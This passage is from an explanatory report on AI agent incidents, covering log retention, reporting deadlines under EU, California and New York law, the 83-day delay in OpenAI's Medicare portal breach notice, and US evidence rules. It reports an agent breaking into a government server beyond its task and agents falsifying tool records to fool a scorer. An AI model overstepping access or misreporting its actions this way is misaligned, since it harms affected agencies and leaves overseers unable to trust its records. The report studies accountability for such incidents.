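Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers. Both duties cover only logs under the company's control, so a deployer whose agent runs on a provider's servers may have little to keep. Six months may be too short. In August 2026, Anthropic found an incident from January that its earlier search had missed, and a company that kept logs for only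 six months could already have deleted the evidence.

Most agents fall outside these rules. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes two groups of high-risk systems. The first covers uses listed in Annex III of the act, such as recruitment, credit assessment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The second covers AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally belong to the first group, while the coding agent in the build example would belong to neither.

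Even for high-risk systems, the logging and retention duties do not yet apply. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. According to Legal 500, a system already on the market before the relevant date generally falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. An investigator in 2028 may therefore find that only one of two similar recruitment agents had to keep a log.

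ISO/IEC 24970, a standard on AI system logging, is meant to supply some of the detail missing from Article 12 of the EU AI Act. It describes common logging capabilities, requirements, and an information model, which defines the types of information in a log and how they relate. Companies would use it alongside a risk management system. In 2025 it became a Draft International Standard, the version that national standards bodies vote on. Following an ISO standard is voluntary. Doing so would give a company a legal presumption of compliance with the Act only if the European Commission listed a European version of the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

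### How quickly a company must report

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and in any case before a fixed deadline. It may send an incomplete report first and add to it later.

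Under Article 73, the provider must also inform the authorities before investigating in any way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This resembles the police principle that investigators should not change data a court may rely on. A company that rewrote an agent's prompt before informing the authorities, to see whether the behaviour stopped, could break the rule unless it worked on a copy.

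Article 73 probably has little practical effect before December 2027, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules that classify them are among those postponed. The postponement does not name Article 73 itself, which is in a different chapter. Article 55 already requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those the act treats as posing systemic risk, to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. According to Legal 500, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

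California (SB 53) and New York (the RAISE Act) have passed laws for developers of frontier models, meaning models trained with very large amounts of computing power.

| Law | Deadline | What starts the clock | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | becoming aware of the incident | depends on postponed rules |
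| California, SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | discovering the incident | in force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | determining that an incident occurred | takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

New York's deadline is one fifth as long as California's ordinary one, but the two periods may start at different moments. Suppose a monitoring tool flags an agent on Monday and staff confirm on Friday that it caused a reportable incident. If Friday is the date of determination, New York's 72 hours end the following Monday. A regulator could argue that the company already knew enough on Tuesday to make that determination. To respond, the company would need a second timeline showing what its staff knew and when.

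California's law covers only "critical safety incidents", of which there are four kinds. Three require actual harm: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

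This fourth kind requires a developer to judge intent, the hardest question in an investigation, at the beginning. The agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified some of their tool records, but METR found that, when they gave a reason, they were trying to fool an imagined scorer. Whether that counts as deceiving the developer depends partly on intent, so a developer would need at least a provisional view of it before knowing whether the law required a report.

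### The Medicare portal: 83 days from access to notice

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) builds a timeline from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the minister for government services tabled in parliament on 23 November after a senator requested them. The times are in Australian Eastern Standard Time (UTC+10).

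| Event | Eastern Australia | UTC |
|---|---|---|
| the agent gets into the portal | about 04:00–05:00, 19 June | about 18:00–19:00, 18 June |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | by 12 August | not given |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 02:42, 10 September | 16:42, 9 September |
| the agency's security staff see the email | 14:12, 11 September | 04:12, 11 September |
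| the agency confirms the vulnerability | 15 September | not given |

The AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* dates the access to 18 June, while Australian accounts date the notice to 10 September. Each date is correct in its own time zone, but subtracting one from the other gives 84 days instead of the correct 83.

About 54 of the 83 days passed before the date by which OpenAI had documented the incident, and another 29 passed before it told the agency. OpenAI may have learned of the incident somewhat earlier in August, so the second delay was at least 29 days. Counting from 12 August, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 15 August and a 15-day deadline on 27 August. But probably neither state law would have required a report, because nobody is known to have been hurt and the break-in doesn't fit California's category of deception.

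The email went to an address for security tips from the public. Staff checked that mailbox once a day, according to Guardian Australia, as relayed by Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September, and the incident did not come up. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of it nine days after the email. A reporting law therefore needs to specify who must receive a report and when.

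The email also shows how much useful detail a first notice can contain. OpenAI wrote that its model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. The model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI had found "no evidence" that the model accessed personal information or patient-level records. That finding depends on the quality of OpenAI's transcripts and its search of them, but the agency could use the email to start checking its server at once.

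OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee on AI on 6 October that the delay occurred because OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). He called the company's response "not good enough" and said it was better to notify with partial information. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the email.

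Kwon's last admission makes OpenAI's own records especially important. OpenAI found the incident by reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs, which it could do only because it had kept the transcripts. The agency could have lost its own evidence during the delay. If it had kept its server logs for only 60 days, the entries for the break-in would have expired around 18 August, more than three weeks before the email arrived.

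OpenAI appears to have become faster at reporting incidents. TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza. "Musimy jeszcze wiele zrobić, aby odbudować zaufanie"*, relaying the BBC, reports Kwon as saying that OpenAI had told the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. He credited real-time monitoring of models in training. This is one case, and the 48-hour figure comes from OpenAI.

### What Australia has established since

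The hearings have clarified who knew what, but not whether anyone broke the law. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the agent got in without breaking any current law. It also reports that the federal police told the inquiry they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, but the lack of an investigation doesn't show that the agent's access was legal. When reporters asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had broken no law, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, avoided a direct answer, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

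On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate review by its own agencies, but it did not publish the findings. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the third recommendation, that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Another is that departments explore a criminal offence for a company whose model does harm that the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent". Under such an offence, records of the company's monitoring, alerts and approvals could matter as much as the agent's transcript.

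None of this is law yet. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations create no reporting duty and set no start date. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

The parliamentary committee has since published its final report, with 46 recommendations. *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a summary by the law firm Piper Alderman, lists among them clear reporting deadlines and independent evaluators with "employee-like access" to AI companies. The committee also wants to stop regulators from using certain compulsory incident reports to impose penalties, although they could still investigate independently. This should make companies less afraid to report early. But a regulator seeking a penalty would need other evidence, and in a case like Medicare the affected agency may have very little.

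### Proof in a US federal court

Reporting an incident doesn't prove it in court. Suppose the owner of the billing code sues in a US federal court because the agent accessed the code's repository during run 4417. The owner offers three exhibits: an extract from the hosting service's access log, a summary of the run written by a language model, and an expert's finding that the agent was looking for the missing file.

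| Exhibit | Main rules | Likely challenge |
|---|---|---|
| log extract | 901 and 902 | Is this the service's real log, and does the service record accurately? |
| model-written summary | 1006; 702 if it contains expert conclusions | Does it reflect the records, and can anyone explain how the model reached its conclusions? |
| intent finding | 702 and *Daubert* | Can this method reliably show why the agent acted? |

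Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires a party offering a log extract to produce enough evidence to support a finding that the extract is what the party claims. The party can do this by describing the system that produced the log and showing that it produces accurate results. Under Rule 902, a certification can often replace a live witness. A qualified person, such as an engineer at the hosting service, can certify that the system produces accurate records under Rule 902(13), and a qualified person can certify a copy of electronic data under Rule 902(14), usually by comparing hashes. The other side must receive notice and a fair chance to object.

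The two certificates address different objections. A matching hash shows that the extract is a true copy, but not that the service's clock was right. Neither certificate shows that run 4417 held the token.

Hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it asserts is true, is less of an obstacle. The federal rules define a statement as something a person asserts, so courts have generally treated fully automatic output as outside the hearsay rule. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court applied this reasoning to a marker that Google Earth had placed automatically from coordinates. The same argument could cover an agent's reasoning text, though this is largely untested. Even if courts accepted it, the text could still be unreliable. Messages in a transcript from people, such as Dana Ruiz, need separate analysis.

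A model-written summary is easy to authenticate, because an engineer can confirm which model wrote it and when. The parties would instead dispute its accuracy. Rule 1006 allows a summary of records too voluminous to examine conveniently in court, provided the other side can inspect the originals. A statement that the token read the billing repository at 10:03:07 could qualify if somebody had checked it against the log. The phrase "misled by an outside page" would be harder to admit, because no record contains that conclusion.

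If an expert adopts the conclusion, Rule 702 applies. The party offering the testimony must show that, more likely than not, it will help the court or jury, rests on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods and applies them reliably. An expert who merely repeats the model's text would struggle to show that the methods were reliable and reliably applied. This would be much easier for an expert who used the model to find passages, then read them and tested other explanations.

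A party might try to avoid these requirements by offering the model's output without an expert. Proposed Rule 707 would prevent this by applying Rule 702's reliability requirements to machine-generated evidence that would be subject to them if a witness gave it. It would exempt the output of simple scientific instruments. Some critics fear that a special rule would encourage parties to offer such evidence without an expert, leaving the other side no expert to cross-examine.

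Rule 707 is not in force. The federal judiciary published it for comment in August 2025, and the comment period closed on 16 February 2026. It then needs approval from further judicial bodies and the Supreme Court, and Congress has time to block it, so the earliest it could take effect is 1 December 2027. Until then, judges can apply the existing rules, including Rule 403, which lets them exclude evidence whose risk of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value.

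A court can still reject an expert's conclusion about intent even if the records are authentic and the quotations accurate. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told judges to consider whether an expert's method is testable, whether other experts have reviewed it, what its error rate is, whether standards control its use, and whether the field accepts it.

An expert who only read run 4417's chain of thought would have trouble giving an error rate, because the omission rates that Chen and colleagues reported come from multiple-choice questions, a very different task from a coding agent choosing a repository. Replays with and without the issue-page comment would be easier to defend, because the expert could report the number of runs and the margin of error. A judge might admit those results as evidence of what influences the agent, but exclude the claim that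 they establish its goal that morning.

The finding might also not bear directly on liability, because courts decide whether people and companies are liable, not agents. If the owner had to prove that Dana Ruiz or her employer intended the access, evidence of the run's goal would support that only indirectly, and her instruction to repair the build would matter more. In a criminal case, Rule 704(b) also bars an expert from stating whether the defendant had a mental state that is part of the crime.
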